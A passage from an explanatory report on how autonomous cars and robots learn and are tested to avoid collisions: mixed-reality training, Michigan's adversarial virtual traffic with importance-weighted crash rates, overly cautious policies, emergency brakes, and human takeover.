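| Detailed model, generated paths only | 62.1 cm | 52.5 cm |
| Detailed model, then recorded paths | 26.3 cm | 35 cm |

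Voogd and colleagues report no errors for the hardware-in-the-loop stage. They also list vehicle-in-the-loop and proving ground as separate stages, but describe only one set of tests with the real car, in a closed parking lot in Leuven where everything but the path was physical.

The policy that scored best in simulation was not the best on the real car. It had been trained with the simple model and came first even though the researchers tested it on the detailed one. On the real car, its error almost tripled, while the performance of the policy trained with the detailed model and recorded paths dropped much less.

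The result is less clear path by path. On one of the four paths driven with the real car, the policy with the best average did worst of the three, with an error of 59 cm. The simulated averages cover eight paths and the real ones only four, or three for the policy trained with the simple model. This may be why the policy trained only on generated paths appears to do better on the real car than in simulation. The researchers do not report how many times they repeated each drive. The test paths may also have resembled the training paths, since both came from parking lots, possibly the same one.

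An average error of 35 cm is decent for a first attempt but not good enough for a road. A car 1.8 metres wide has 85 cm to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane. On the worst path, the error averaged 59 cm with a standard deviation of 41 cm, so the car would sometimes have crossed the lane line.

In several of the physical tests, the steering wheel locked at random, a problem that nobody had simulated. The policy still usually recovered and returned to the path. Starting each training run away from the path probably helped, since the policy had learned how to get back.

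The car had no obstacles, fixed or moving, in its way in any of these tests. A separate planner could give such a policy a path around obstacles, as one did for Ohio State's conventional controller, but the policy itself would hit a pedestrian standing on that path.

### Continuing to learn on the vehicle

Voogd and colleagues stopped training before the policy reached the car. In *Methodology for Real-World Automated Function Development*, Badalian, Picerno and colleagues (2025) start training in simulation, move to a hardware-in-the-loop set-up and finish on a real vehicle. The Cambridge group trained its miniature car in a similar way, but without the hardware-in-the-loop stage.

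A car's control unit has to respond on time and has little computing power to spare for training a neural network. Badalian and colleagues use LExCI, an open-source program that separates driving from learning. A device connected to the vehicle runs the current policy and records what happens. A more powerful computer collects the records, improves the policy and sends it back. *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* explains that the policy has to keep up with the function it controls. Learning can take longer because the vehicle doesn't have to wait for it during a manoeuvre.

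As in Cambridge, the policy learns from the vehicle's actual delays and friction. But a new version of the policy can be worse than the last. This happened twice with the Cambridge car, harmlessly, because the traffic was virtual. One way to limit the danger is residual reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns only a correction to an existing controller. If engineers cap the correction, even a bad policy can't change the controller's commands by much.

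Badalian and colleagues report that their method can produce strategies that outperform conventional controllers in realistic scenarios. They present it as a way to develop many kinds of control functions, with no special role for virtual traffic or collisions. Their work is therefore evidence that a real vehicle can be part of the training, but not that it can learn to avoid other road users this way.

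### A model that learned to move like a car

*A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Zhang, Badakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator from Eindhoven University of Technology and Siemens that uses 1/10-scale cars to avoid the cost and space of full-size ones. The cars drive in a laboratory of 7 by 3 metres, which represents a virtual neighbourhood of 70 by 30 metres with five pedestrian crossings. Tracking cameras measure the cars' positions, and a projector shows the virtual streets on the floor. The researchers used machine learning to model the car, while its driving followed fixed rules.

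The researchers trained a neural network to predict the car's speed from its recent speeds and commands, using 92,077 samples from physical drives at up to 4 metres per second. They added an equal number of samples consisting only of zeros, so that the model would learn to keep the car still when there was no command to move. In a test drive, the model matched the physical car's speed better than a simple formula did. The physical car and the two simulated versions followed nearly the same path, but this is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy because the same type of controller steered each of them along it.

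Zhang and colleagues call this model a digital twin as well, although it can drive without a physical car. In one experiment, it served as another car in the traffic. A virtual car that uses the learned model speeds up and slows down as a physical one does, which could correct a flaw in the Cambridge experiment, where the virtual cars could brake harder than any physical car. Fixed rules still determine the virtual car's decisions.

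Under the basic form of its rules, the physical car drives normally if a pedestrian or red light is more than 15 metres away, slows down between 15 and 10 metres, and stops at 10 metres or less. In demonstrations, it stopped for a virtual car ahead and for a virtual pedestrian, and it kept its distance from a slow virtual car. No failure rates were reported.

The small scale also affects the results. The simulator multiplies distances by ten, so unless the researchers also adjust the clock, a car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared in the laboratory appears to brake at 30 in the virtual neighbourhood, which no ordinary full-size car can do. A controller that stops the car in time in this laboratory could therefore stop too late on a road.

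### Which cars learned

The table shows what each group trained, where the training took place and what drove the physical car.

| System | What was learned | Where | What drove the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State | Braking for pedestrians | Simulation | A person, fixed rules or a conventional controller |
| Voogd and colleagues | Steering along a path | Simulation, partly with recorded paths | The learned policy, without further learning |
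| Badalian and colleagues | Control functions | Simulation, hardware-in-the-loop and a real vehicle | The policy, while still learning |
| Zhang and colleagues | A model of the car's speed | Recorded drives at 1/10 scale | Fixed rules |

Only Badalian and colleagues trained on a real vehicle. The Ohio State group had the most suitable set-up for learning from virtual collisions, with a full-size car, a virtual street and a policy that had already learned to brake. However, the group did not run the policy in the car.

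## The Michigan experiment: virtual drivers trained to create dangerous situations

Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan reversed the usual arrangement by training the virtual traffic instead of the car. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, a real automated car drove on test tracks using a driving program that did not change. The virtual cars around it had learned when to cut in, brake or accelerate to make a crash likely. Feng, Sun and colleagues wanted to find out how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic without having to wait for those crashes to happen.

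### Why ordinary driving teaches so little about crashes

Feng and colleagues put the crash rate of an average US driver at about 1.9 per million miles, or roughly one every 530,000 miles. In a simulation that updates ten times a second, a car travelling at 60 miles per hour would go through more than 300 million steps for each crash.

A computer can simulate that many steps, but it's hard to learn anything from them. Suppose the virtual drivers earn 20 points whenever the automated car crashes and nothing otherwise. After each batch of runs, the learning software calculates an adjustment for every recorded action:

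adjustment = estimated return × direction that makes the action more likely

The software then changes the policy by the average of these adjustments. When a crash happens, the 20 points count in favour of every action in that run, including a lane change half a minute earlier by a car that had nothing to do with the crash. The irrelevant actions differ from crash to crash, so their adjustments would cancel out over thousands of crashes, but the software has only a handful.

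The number of possible manoeuvres makes this worse. In one of the Michigan experiments, the policy controlled the eight cars nearest to the automated car. For each car, it could choose a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 rates of acceleration and braking, for a total of 33 options. The eight cars together had about 1.4 trillion possible combinations of actions every tenth of a second, and nearly all of them were harmless.

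Liu and Feng call the shortage of informative data the "curse of rarity" in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022). They note that a small absolute error in estimating the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre can be fatal when that probability is around one in a million. A model that puts the probability at zero is off by only one in a million, but a car relying on it would be unprepared for the manoeuvre.

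### Dense deep reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues' remedy is to train only on the moments that matter. They call it dense deep reinforcement learning, because it packs the useful information into a much smaller set of data. It works like this:

1. The simulator runs the traffic and records the positions, speeds and actions of the vehicles every tenth of a second.
2. For each moment, the software estimates how likely the automated car is to crash within a short time, such as the next second. The estimate is deliberately generous, so that it flags too many moments rather than too few.
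3. The software discards the moments without appreciable danger. If a run has no dangerous moment at all, the whole run goes.
4. It joins the remaining moments together, as if each had followed directly from the one before.
5. A standard learning method updates the virtual drivers' policy from the shortened record.

One crash from the study shows the effect of removing uneventful steps and joining the rest. A virtual car cut in from the right and forced the automated car to brake. This let a second virtual car, further back on the right, change lanes 2.8 seconds later, and it collided with the automated car. Removing the 28 uneventful steps between the cut-in and the second lane change puts the cut-in directly before the manoeuvre it made possible, so the reward for the crash reaches the cut-in more easily.

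Throwing away nearly all the data sounds reckless, but the mathematics supports it. Feng and colleagues define a moment as uncritical if nothing the virtual cars could do would change the expected return:

expected return after action a = expected return of the situation, for every action a

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. If all the actions are worth the same, these changes cancel out on average and the moment adds only noise. Feng and colleagues prove that leaving out such moments doesn't change the average adjustment and never makes it noisier. If adjustments are also about equally large in critical and uncritical moments, the variance falls at least in proportion to the share of moments removed. That assumption is reasonable early in training, when the network's values are still random, which is also when ordinary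 training gets stuck.

The researchers tested this on the task with eight virtual cars on a simulated three-lane highway. They trained one policy on all the data and another on only the critical moments, keeping everything else the same. The filter removed 80.5% of the runs completely and 99.3% of all steps. The policy trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while the one trained on all the data never made progress.

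In practice, the filter is an approximation. If it misses a manoeuvre that sets up a crash several seconds later, the virtual drivers get no credit for it and won't learn to use it.

### Turning a dangerous simulation into an ordinary crash rate

A car that crashes often among hostile virtual drivers isn't necessarily unsafe on a normal road. To estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic, Feng and colleagues use importance weights, which make a crash count less if the virtual drivers made it more likely.

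Suppose that in ordinary traffic another driver cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 encounters, and the automated car fails to avoid one in ten of these cut-ins. The true rate is then one crash per million encounters. Now the virtual drivers make the cut-in 1,000 times more frequent, or one in 100 encounters:

| | Ordinary traffic | Dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters simulated | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
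| Expected cut-ins | 100 | 100 |
| Expected crashes | 10 | 10 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| Weighted crashes | 10 | 0.01 |
| Estimated crash rate | 1 per million | 1 per million |

Both methods give the same crash rate, but testing in the dangerous traffic takes a thousandth as many encounters. Without the weights, the estimated crash rate from that traffic would be one per thousand encounters.

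For a whole run, the weight is a product over all its steps:

weight = (P₁/q₁) × (P₂/q₂) × (P₃/q₃) × …

Here p is the probability, in ordinary traffic, of what the virtual cars did at a given step, and q is the probability of the same behaviour in the dangerous traffic. A crash that needed two independent manoeuvres, each made 1,000 times more frequent, counts as one millionth of a crash. The method is unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average, as long as every crash that could happen in ordinary traffic can still happen in the dangerous traffic. If the virtual drivers never performed some manoeuvre, weighting could not account for the crashes it would have caused.

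The estimated crash rate also depends on the model of ordinary traffic. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as drivers in the model, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be ten times too low, however many runs the researchers add. Feng and colleagues therefore based their main model on large collections of recorded driving. They couldn't use the standard drivers in SUMO, the open-source traffic simulator they used, because those drivers are designed never to crash.

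### Learning when to be dangerous

If the virtual cars attacked all the time, the test would be inefficient. Many of the resulting crashes would be so unlikely on a real road that they would have little effect on the result. A rare crash among normally behaving cars would be given so much weight that it could change the result substantially by itself. So the virtual drivers behave normally most of the time and have to learn when an attack is worthwhile.

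At each critical moment, the software picks the most dangerous nearby car and the most dangerous maneuver it could make. The learned policy sets only the probability, between 0.1% and 99.9%, that the car makes that maneuver. All the other cars behave as in ordinary traffic.

The reward for a run is:

reward = −(1 if the automated car crashed, otherwise 0) × W₁ × W₂

W₁ is the run's importance weight under the policy being trained, and W₂ is its weight under the policy that collected the data. The virtual drivers lose points for a crash, but they still learn to create dangerous situations because a separate, fixed policy collects the data and makes the dangerous move 1% of the time. The policy being trained can't prevent the crashes in that data. It can only reduce the penalty for them by making the manoeuvres that led to them more probable, which lowers W₁.

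For example, the cut-in that happens once in 100,000 encounters happens once in 100 under the data-collecting policy, so W₂ is 0.001. If the new policy gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, W₁ is 0.1 and the penalty for the crash is 0.0001 points. If the new policy gives it a probability of 1 in 10, the penalty is a thousand times smaller. The researchers rescaled these tiny numbers for training. Raising the probability of an attack everywhere doesn't help, though, because it increases the weight of crashes that happen when the car doesn't attack.

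Feng and colleagues also tried letting the new policy collect its own data. The policy could then lower its losses by avoiding crashes that were hard to evaluate, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.

In the basic simulation, where each run covered 400 metres of two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused about 3.2 crashes per 1,000 runs, about 20,000 times the rate of 1.6 per 10 million for ordinary traffic. After weighting, the results of the two methods agreed on the overall crash rate and the types of crash, within the precision of the test. They also agreed on near-collisions, measured by time to collision, the distance between bumpers, and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

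However, the test was only about 2,100 times faster, because the crashes had unequal weights. With equal weights, about 30 crashes are enough to estimate a rare crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence. The test with trained traffic needed about 290 for the same precision, judging by its crash rate and average number of runs.

### A real Lincoln among virtual cars

For the physical tests, the group used a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. The car drove on a 4 km highway loop at the American Center for Mobility (ACM) in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and on the streets of Mcity, the university's test track, which has intersections and roundabouts.

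The car sent its position to the simulation by radio, and transmitters along the track sent back the positions of the virtual cars. The average delay was 33 milliseconds, during which a car at 72 km/h travels about 66 cm. The researchers also drew the virtual cars into the picture from the Lincoln's front camera, but Autoware's planning software got their positions from the radio messages. As with the Cambridge car, the tests could therefore reveal bad decisions but not a failure to detect another vehicle.

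The table compares how many tests each method needs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, ACM highway | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
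| Real car, Mcity streets | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

Feng and colleagues sum this up as a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The high end comes from the track tests with the real car, because those tests used a simpler traffic model. With realistic traffic, the method would still have needed around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so the researchers switched to randomised versions of the same IDM and MOBIL formulas that controlled the Cambridge traffic. The speed-up of about 1,000 to 2,000 times is the better guide to what the method achieves in realistic traffic.

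The comparison figures for the tracks must also be calculations, since 25 million laps of the highway loop would be 100 million km. To get a reliable estimate from so few tests, at least one in five or six must have ended in a virtual crash. After weighting, that comes to roughly one crash per million tests. If each test at ACM was one lap, this is about one crash in 2 million miles, or about a quarter of the average US driver's crash rate. This doesn't show that Autoware drove better than people do, because the traffic was simplified and the car was told where every other vehicle was.

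### From testing the car to training it

The Lincoln was not trained on the virtual crashes. Feng and colleagues suggested that near-collisions from the experiment could speed up the training of automated cars because their correct frequencies were known, but left this for a future study.

The most direct way to use such a test is for engineers to learn from the crashes. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), researchers ran about 3,500 simulated tests of an Autoware car on a virtual copy of Mcity, which took around 936 hours of computing. They found various kinds of crash, and one problem arose at a small roundabout when another car edged slightly into the automated car's way and Autoware tried to replan its path. The researchers reported the problem to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. *TeraSim* (2025) provides a freely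 available simulator with both normal and hostile traffic, so other developers can look for such faults in their own software.

Fixing faults one at a time leads to what Liu calls the "seesaw problem". After engineers retrain a driving program on variations of one failure, another side of the same problem appears, or an entirely new one. Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes how the group responded, in a study for *Nature Communications*, by training the driving algorithm on near-collisions as well as crashes. Near-collisions are about a thousand times more common than crashes in simulated tests, and they include a manoeuvre that worked. After a cut-in, for example, a crash shows that braking late was a mistake, while a near-collision may show that braking half a second earlier was enough. CCAT, the transport research centre that helped fund the work, says in its own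 summary, *Self-driving cars*, that the system generates these situations in simulation and prioritises the most valuable ones.

In tests at Mcity, the car's safety performance improved by 90%. If this refers to the crash rate, a car that used to crash ten times would now crash once over the same distance. The result is the best evidence so far that dangerous virtual traffic can improve a driving policy as well as test it. But Michigan Engineering gives no crash counts and doesn't mention whether the car also became slower. The training data came from simulation, so the result doesn't show what a policy would learn if the physical car were used in training.

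Other researchers train the car and the traffic in turn, entirely in simulation. In *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024), the virtual cars earn rewards for getting close to the learning car, which is meant to produce near-collisions rather than crashes. The learning car then practises among them in the CARLA simulator, and the cycle repeats. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) starts with short recordings of real traffic made by the robotaxi company Waymo. It alternates between creating more dangerous versions of the recordings and training the driving policy on them. The trained policy braked in time and changed lanes appropriately in the dangerous versions.

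### When a car learns to expect the worst

A policy trained in dangerous traffic can become too cautious, because it learns from how often dangerous behaviour occurs in training. Liu and Feng warn that a car may drive too conservatively if it overestimates the probability of such behaviour, and may fail unexpectedly if it underestimates it.

The effect can be large, as in the cut-in example. Suppose a car earns 1 point for overtaking and loses 5,000 for crashing, and overtaking carries the risks given earlier.

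| Training traffic | Crash risk per overtaking | Average loss from crashes | Value of overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in a million | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Dangerous, uncorrected | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | −4 |
| Dangerous, with weights | 1 in 1,000, each counted at 1/1,000 | 0.005 | about 0.995 |

In uncorrected traffic, the car learns never to overtake, which is the right decision given what it has experienced. On a real road, it would hold up everyone behind it. The miniature car in Cambridge became slow enough to cause queues even though its virtual traffic wasn't trying to hit it.

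A policy can learn emergency braking from dangerous traffic without weights to correct the frequencies, because once another car has clearly cut in, the best response is the same whether this happens once a day or once in ten years. The frequency does matter for decisions that the car makes before it knows what will happen, such as how much room to leave or whether to overtake. It also matters when another car's movements are ambiguous. If half the cars that drift towards the lane line in training go on to cut in, the policy will learn to brake hard at every drift. On a real road, nearly all of those drivers would drift back, and the sudden braking could cause a crash from behind.

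Engineers who want a more cautious car can raise the penalty for a crash, which makes every risk count for more, whereas inflated frequencies make the car cautious mainly about the manoeuvres that the virtual drivers happened to favour.

Timidity can also have a cause that weights don't remove. In the basic form of adversarial training, the traffic tries to minimise the same return that the driving policy tries to maximise:

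best policy = the one with the highest expected return against the worst traffic

*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that without limits on the traffic, the policy can lose any useful learning signal and collapse into overly conservative driving. For example, if the car will be hit whatever it does, braking and swerving bring the same penalty. The policy then can't learn which is better, and can improve its score only by avoiding such situations, for instance by barely moving. The paper proposes a curriculum, in which the policy practises on situations it can learn from. Training the virtual cars to cause near-collisions instead of crashes should help for the same reason, since the car could, by definition, survive a near-collision.

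Another approach is to limit how often the opponent can act. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) gives it a fixed budget of disturbances, so it has to save them for when they are most likely to cause a collision. The driving policy is rewarded for efficiency as well as safety, so its goal isn't simply the opposite of the opponent's. The limit makes danger rarer in training, but it also brings back some of the original problem, because the policy has few dangerous examples to learn from.

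Importance weights avoid that trade-off in principle, because the policy can practise on thousands of dangerous encounters while each counts only in proportion to how likely it is in ordinary traffic. To test whether this works in practice, researchers could train two copies of the same driving policy in the same dangerous traffic, one with weights and one without. They would then have to test both in ordinary traffic as well, and record average speed and unnecessary braking along with crashes, because the copy trained without weights might well be too timid yet look like the better driver in dangerous traffic alone.

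## Other ways to learn avoidance: simulation alone, real bumps, automatic braking and human takeover

The Cambridge car needed an empty track, six tracking cameras and a simulation that kept pace with it. Other researchers have taught robots to avoid collisions without this combination, by training entirely in simulation, letting a small car hit soft walls, giving the robot an automatic brake or having a person ready to take over. Every method needs some signal that the robot has made a mistake, but the methods differ in what it takes to get one.

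### Simulation alone

Zero-shot transfer means moving a policy from simulation to a physical robot without any further training. If it always worked, there would be little reason to train in mixed reality.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*, used it for a drone that races through gates with obstacles scattered between them. The policy receives a small depth image, the drone's motion and the positions of the next two gates. It sets the drone's thrust and turning speed thirty times a second.

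In training, a crash cost 4 points and passing a gate earned 5. The drone also lost points for being close to an obstacle:

closeness penalty per step = 0.01 / (distance to the nearest obstacle + a small constant)

The gates make this penalty hard to set, because a gate's frame is also an obstacle. If the penalty is too high, the drone learns to fly around the gates instead of through them. At 10 cm, the penalty is at most 0.1 points per step, compared with 5 points for a gate. Still, the drone completed all 30 simulated laps with the penalty and only 11 of 30 without it.

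Training took 100 million steps for each track. At 30 steps a second, a physical drone would have to fly non-stop for about 39 days to complete them. The simulator produced around 6,000 images a second, so it could generate 100 million images in under five hours.

Sun and colleagues first flew the real drone while its policy received depth images from the simulator. They call this hardware-in-the-loop, but it is mixed reality as this report uses the term. The policy completed every lap, at speeds of up to about 10 metres per second. The researchers then set up physical gates and obstacles, lowered the speed limit to 8 metres per second and flew the drone three times on each of three tracks. It completed all nine flights without a collision.

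The laps took 16% to 23% longer than with virtual obstacles. Lowering the speed from 10 to 8 metres per second would alone add 25%, so the lap times give no sign that the physical obstacles slowed the drone down. But nine flights are too few to rule out frequent crashes, since a drone that crashed on 28% of its flights would still complete nine in a row about one time in twenty. The policy also relied on tracking cameras for its position, and it fails on track layouts it has not trained on.

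Mixed-reality training would probably have added little here, since the mixed-reality test showed no problems. If the drone had hit virtual obstacles in that test, the researchers could have continued training in the same set-up. It seems sensible for other projects to train in simulation first, then test in mixed reality, and train there only if the test goes badly.

In the second example, *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance*, Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm with seven joints to reach a target among ten simulated spheres. The policy receives the distance to the nearest surface and the direction that leads away from it, rather than an image. Some versions receive these values only for the hand, while others also receive them for four more points along the arm. The simulator calculates the values from exact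 shapes, and the physical arm gets them from a depth camera, so the policy doesn't have to handle the difference between rendered and real images.

In the simplest version of the reward, the arm loses points at every step in proportion to its distance from the target, and twice as many while it is touching something. During contact, it therefore loses an extra 0.4 points per step when it is 40 cm from the target, but only 0.05 when it is 5 cm away. This penalty does little to discourage collisions just before the arm reaches the target.

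Training took about two to four and a half hours on a laptop. The best version reached the target without contact in 78 of 100 simulated tests. On the physical arm, with two stationary obstacles, the two versions with the extra points each succeeded in 7 of 10 tests. That is compatible with a true success rate of about 35% to 93%, so it's impossible to tell whether the policy performed worse on the physical arm than in simulation. One of these policies also changed the arm's path when an obstacle moved into its way, although it had trained only with stationary ones. Ikeshima and colleagues give no success rate for this.

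They attribute some of the collisions to the camera, which could not see behind the obstacles. Practice with virtual obstacles wouldn't help if the policy received exact distances to them, because nothing would be hidden. Inserting the obstacles into the depth camera's data might help, but so would simulating a camera with the same blind spots, and that wouldn't require the real arm. A robot arm bolted to a table also usually follows its commands closely, so its physical motion offers less to learn from than a skidding car's.

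### Letting a small car hit the wall

A small enough car can learn from real crashes. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, put a 1/10-scale car on an indoor course walled with soft duct hoses and let it learn from scratch. It used only a laser scanner, a motion sensor and wheel sensors, with no map or tracking cameras. After a collision, a conventional controller backed the car away from the wall and the policy took over again. People only had to put the car on the course and change its batteries.

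The car's reward at each step is its speed divided by 10 metres per second, and a collision subtracts ten times that amount. At 2 metres per second, the car earns 0.2 points per step and loses 2 points if it hits a wall, which is as much as it earns in half a second of driving. The penalty grows with speed, whereas the Cambridge car was penalised less for faster virtual crashes.

Learning software usually treats a collision as the end of the run, so it counts no rewards after it. That makes no sense for a car that is driving again two seconds later. Honda and colleagues include what comes after the recovery:

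return from a crash = −penalty + γᴸ × return after recovery

L is the number of steps until the policy drives again, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A car that could drive at 2 metres per second forever would have a return of 20. If it crashes and needs 38 steps to recover (the average in one simulated course), its return is about 11.5, compared with −2 under the usual method.

The difference matters because the fastest line around a course passes close to the walls. With the usual method, the return drops steeply just before a collision, and the neural network smooths out the drop, so its estimates are least accurate near the walls. In a simulation of the smaller course, the car crashed in 70% of test runs with the usual method and in 3% with the new one. When the researchers treated recovery as taking no time, the car crashed in every run.

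The table shows results on the physical course, where a lap is about 13 metres. Each test run ended at the first collision or after 500 steps (25 seconds).

| Method | Average score | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner, no learning | 8.6 | 1.56 m/s |
| Learning, collision ends the run | 2.2 | 1.22 m/s |
| ReBound | 73.3 | 2.01 m/s |

At 2 metres per second a lap takes about 6.5 seconds, though Honda and colleagues do not report lap times. The trained car still crashed. Its average score was 73, with a standard deviation of 61, and a full run at that speed would score about 100, so some runs ended early. On a second course with a 40-metre lap, the car averaged about half a lap per run after further training.

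Training on the first course took up to 900 episodes, each ending after 500 steps or once the car had recovered from a collision. That is at most about six hours of driving, plus pauses for computing, and up to about 900 crashes. The researchers trained each method only once on the physical course, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Learning from real bumps doesn't scale up to full-size cars. A 3 kg model car at 3 metres per second has about 14 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1,500 kg car at 15 metres per second has about 170,000. Honda and colleagues assume that the car can recover from every collision, which they acknowledge is a limitation. For a small car, though, real bumps have two advantages over virtual ones. The wall pushes back, so the car can learn from what happens after an impact, and nobody has to build a virtual scene.

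### A racing car with virtual track edges

In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) also trained a 1/10-scale car on a physical track, but with virtual crashes. The edges of the track existed only in software, and the cones beside it were there for human viewers. A run-off area separated the edges from physical barriers. When the middle of the rear axle crossed an edge, the car received a penalty and a conventional controller steered it back. The researchers don't call this mixed reality, but a physical car that learns from crossing virtual boundaries is very close to it.

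The software also penalised the car for pointing too far from its planned line. The permitted angle grew after each successful lap and shrank after each crossing. This limit gave the controller more time to act before the car reached a barrier.

After a failure, the software also lowered the rewards for the steps leading up to it. If the penalty is 10 points and covers five steps, the last step loses an extra 10 points and the four before it lose 8, 6, 4 and 2, going backward. In simulation, this made little difference to the average lap time, but the results varied less between training runs.

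The main version used residual reinforcement learning, in which the policy made limited corrections to a conventional controller. It could change the controller's steering by up to about 9 degrees and raise its speed by up to 2 metres per second or lower it by up to 0.5. The lap times below are from a 41-metre track. Each test lasted until the car had completed 20 laps without crossing an edge.

| Controller | Training | Best lap | Average lap | Edge crossings |
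|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | None | 10.41 s | 10.50 s | 0 |
| Conventional with learned correction | About 20 minutes | 9.26 s | 9.56 s | 2 in three tests |
| Learned policy alone | 29 minutes | 12.04 s | 12.33 s | 0 |
| Learned policy alone | 82 minutes | 9.65 s | 9.97 s | 4 |

A learned correction made the car about a second faster per lap after 20 minutes. Without the conventional controller, the policy took about four times as long to reach comparable results. The faster cars also crossed the edges more often, mostly by slightly cutting a corner. This does no damage when the edge is virtual, but the car would hit a real wall in the same place.

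These times show that learning on a physical vehicle can be quick. The task was easier than the one in Cambridge, though, because the edges of a track don't move and there was no other traffic.

### Learning from an emergency brake

Another option is to let the robot drive among physical obstacles and stop it just before it hits them. *SAFER* (Srouji, Thomas and colleagues at Apple, 2022) did this with a self-balancing wheeled robot in an office. A person steered the robot, sometimes deliberately towards obstacles, and the policy learned to correct their commands.

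The software checks whether the robot would hit anything within a short time if it carried on as it was:

look-ahead time = reaction time + speed / (2 × maximum braking)

In that time, the robot covers exactly the distance it needs to react and stop. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a speed of 0.5 metres per second, a robot that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 17.5 cm. If an obstacle is within that distance, the robot brakes as hard as it can. If the obstacle is further away but within twice that distance, the policy proposes a new speed and direction. The software then tries 25 similar commands and picks the best.

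The policy loses 35 points each time the brake comes on, so it learns from near-collisions, as the Cambridge car did, but here the obstacle is physical. It also loses points for driving slowly, departing from the person's commands and getting close to obstacles.

After training, an experienced operator drove the robot around a part of the office it had not trained in, for one hour with each system:

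| System | Collisions | Emergency stops | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 14 | – | 0.47 m/s |
| Brake alone | 4 | 27 | 0.31 m/s |
| Brake and conventional search | 2 | 7 | 0.44 m/s |
| Brake and learned policy | 3 | 8 | 0.53 m/s |
| Brake, policy and search (SAFER) | 1 | 3 | 0.51 m/s |

The drop from 27 emergency stops to 3 is too large to be due to chance, and the robot was also faster. The differences between one, two and three collisions mean little.

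With the brake alone, the robot had four collisions in an hour, so the brake would probably not have prevented every impact during training. It also treats obstacles as stationary. In a separate test, a person walked straight towards the robot 30 times. The robot collided with the person 9 times with the brake alone and once with the full system. A slow, light robot can bump into people without doing much harm, but a car could seriously injure them.

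The penalty also depends on the robot's sensors. If they miss a glass door, the brake doesn't come on and the policy isn't penalised, even if the robot drives into the glass. In mixed reality, the simulation has the position of every virtual obstacle, so it can penalise a collision with one the sensors missed. But a robot with a brake can practise in any ordinary room, among real furniture and people.

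### A person ready to take over

In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a real vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars that were not part of the experiment. A person could take over at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals.

There was no reward function. When the person intervened, the software gave the person's action a value of +1 and the action it replaced a value of −1. It then spread these values to earlier moments, including those when nobody intervened:

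value now = γ × value of the next step

(The full formula also has a term that encourages the policy to try different actions.) If γ is 0.99 and the policy will soon take an action worth −1, the value one second (ten steps) earlier is about −0.9. The policy can therefore learn to avoid the situations that lead to a takeover as well as the actions that cause it.

Training lasted 100,000 steps, which Li and colleagues put at about two hours, but at ten steps a second it comes to nearly 2.8 hours. For the first 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, the vehicle behaved largely at random and the person often took over. By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, although its speed still fluctuated. Takeovers increased again around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced more pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete the route on its own. It then drove a second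 route, where it got around an obstacle and a stationary vehicle and crossed a busy intersection.

That is an impressive result for less than three hours of driving. But the researchers don't say how many test drives they made, and they plot the takeover rate without counting near-collisions.

In their simulated experiments, the car had about 32 collisions in 50,000 training steps with a person supervising. Three standard learning methods without a person had between about 7,400 and 45,000 collisions in a million steps, at least 11 times as many per step. People may pay less attention when a crash is only simulated, but 32 collisions would still be far too many on a campus. Mixed reality would be especially useful for the first 17 minutes, because the vehicle could make its random mistakes around virtual pedestrians.

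### Learning from recorded takeovers

Takeovers can also be used after the drive, as in *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which turned them into short simulated replays. Its driving model describes in words what it is about to do and why, then chooses a path and speed. The model drove in the CARLA simulator while a rule-based program with full information about the traffic checked for mistakes. The program took over for 2.5 seconds if, for example, it predicted a collision within one second.

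For the second before each takeover, the researchers changed the description that the model should have given. A routine remark about slowing down became an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. They did not supply a correct path for that second, because the program had not yet taken over, but the new description could still affect the model's driving, which depends on its own descriptions.

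Next, the model practised each situation in a two-second replay. It made eight attempts, and the software favoured those that scored above their average. An attempt lost points for straying from the program's path, and 30 points for each step in which the car overlapped with another road user. The other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did.

After three rounds, the model completed 73.7% of its test routes without a violation, up from 64.8%. The average time to collision rose from 7.2 to 8.1 seconds. In a separate one-round test, the average time was 8.2 seconds with the collision penalty and 7.5 without it, so the penalty seems to have made the car keep a larger margin. However, this average includes vehicles up to 100 metres away, so it doesn't measure how often the car nearly collided.

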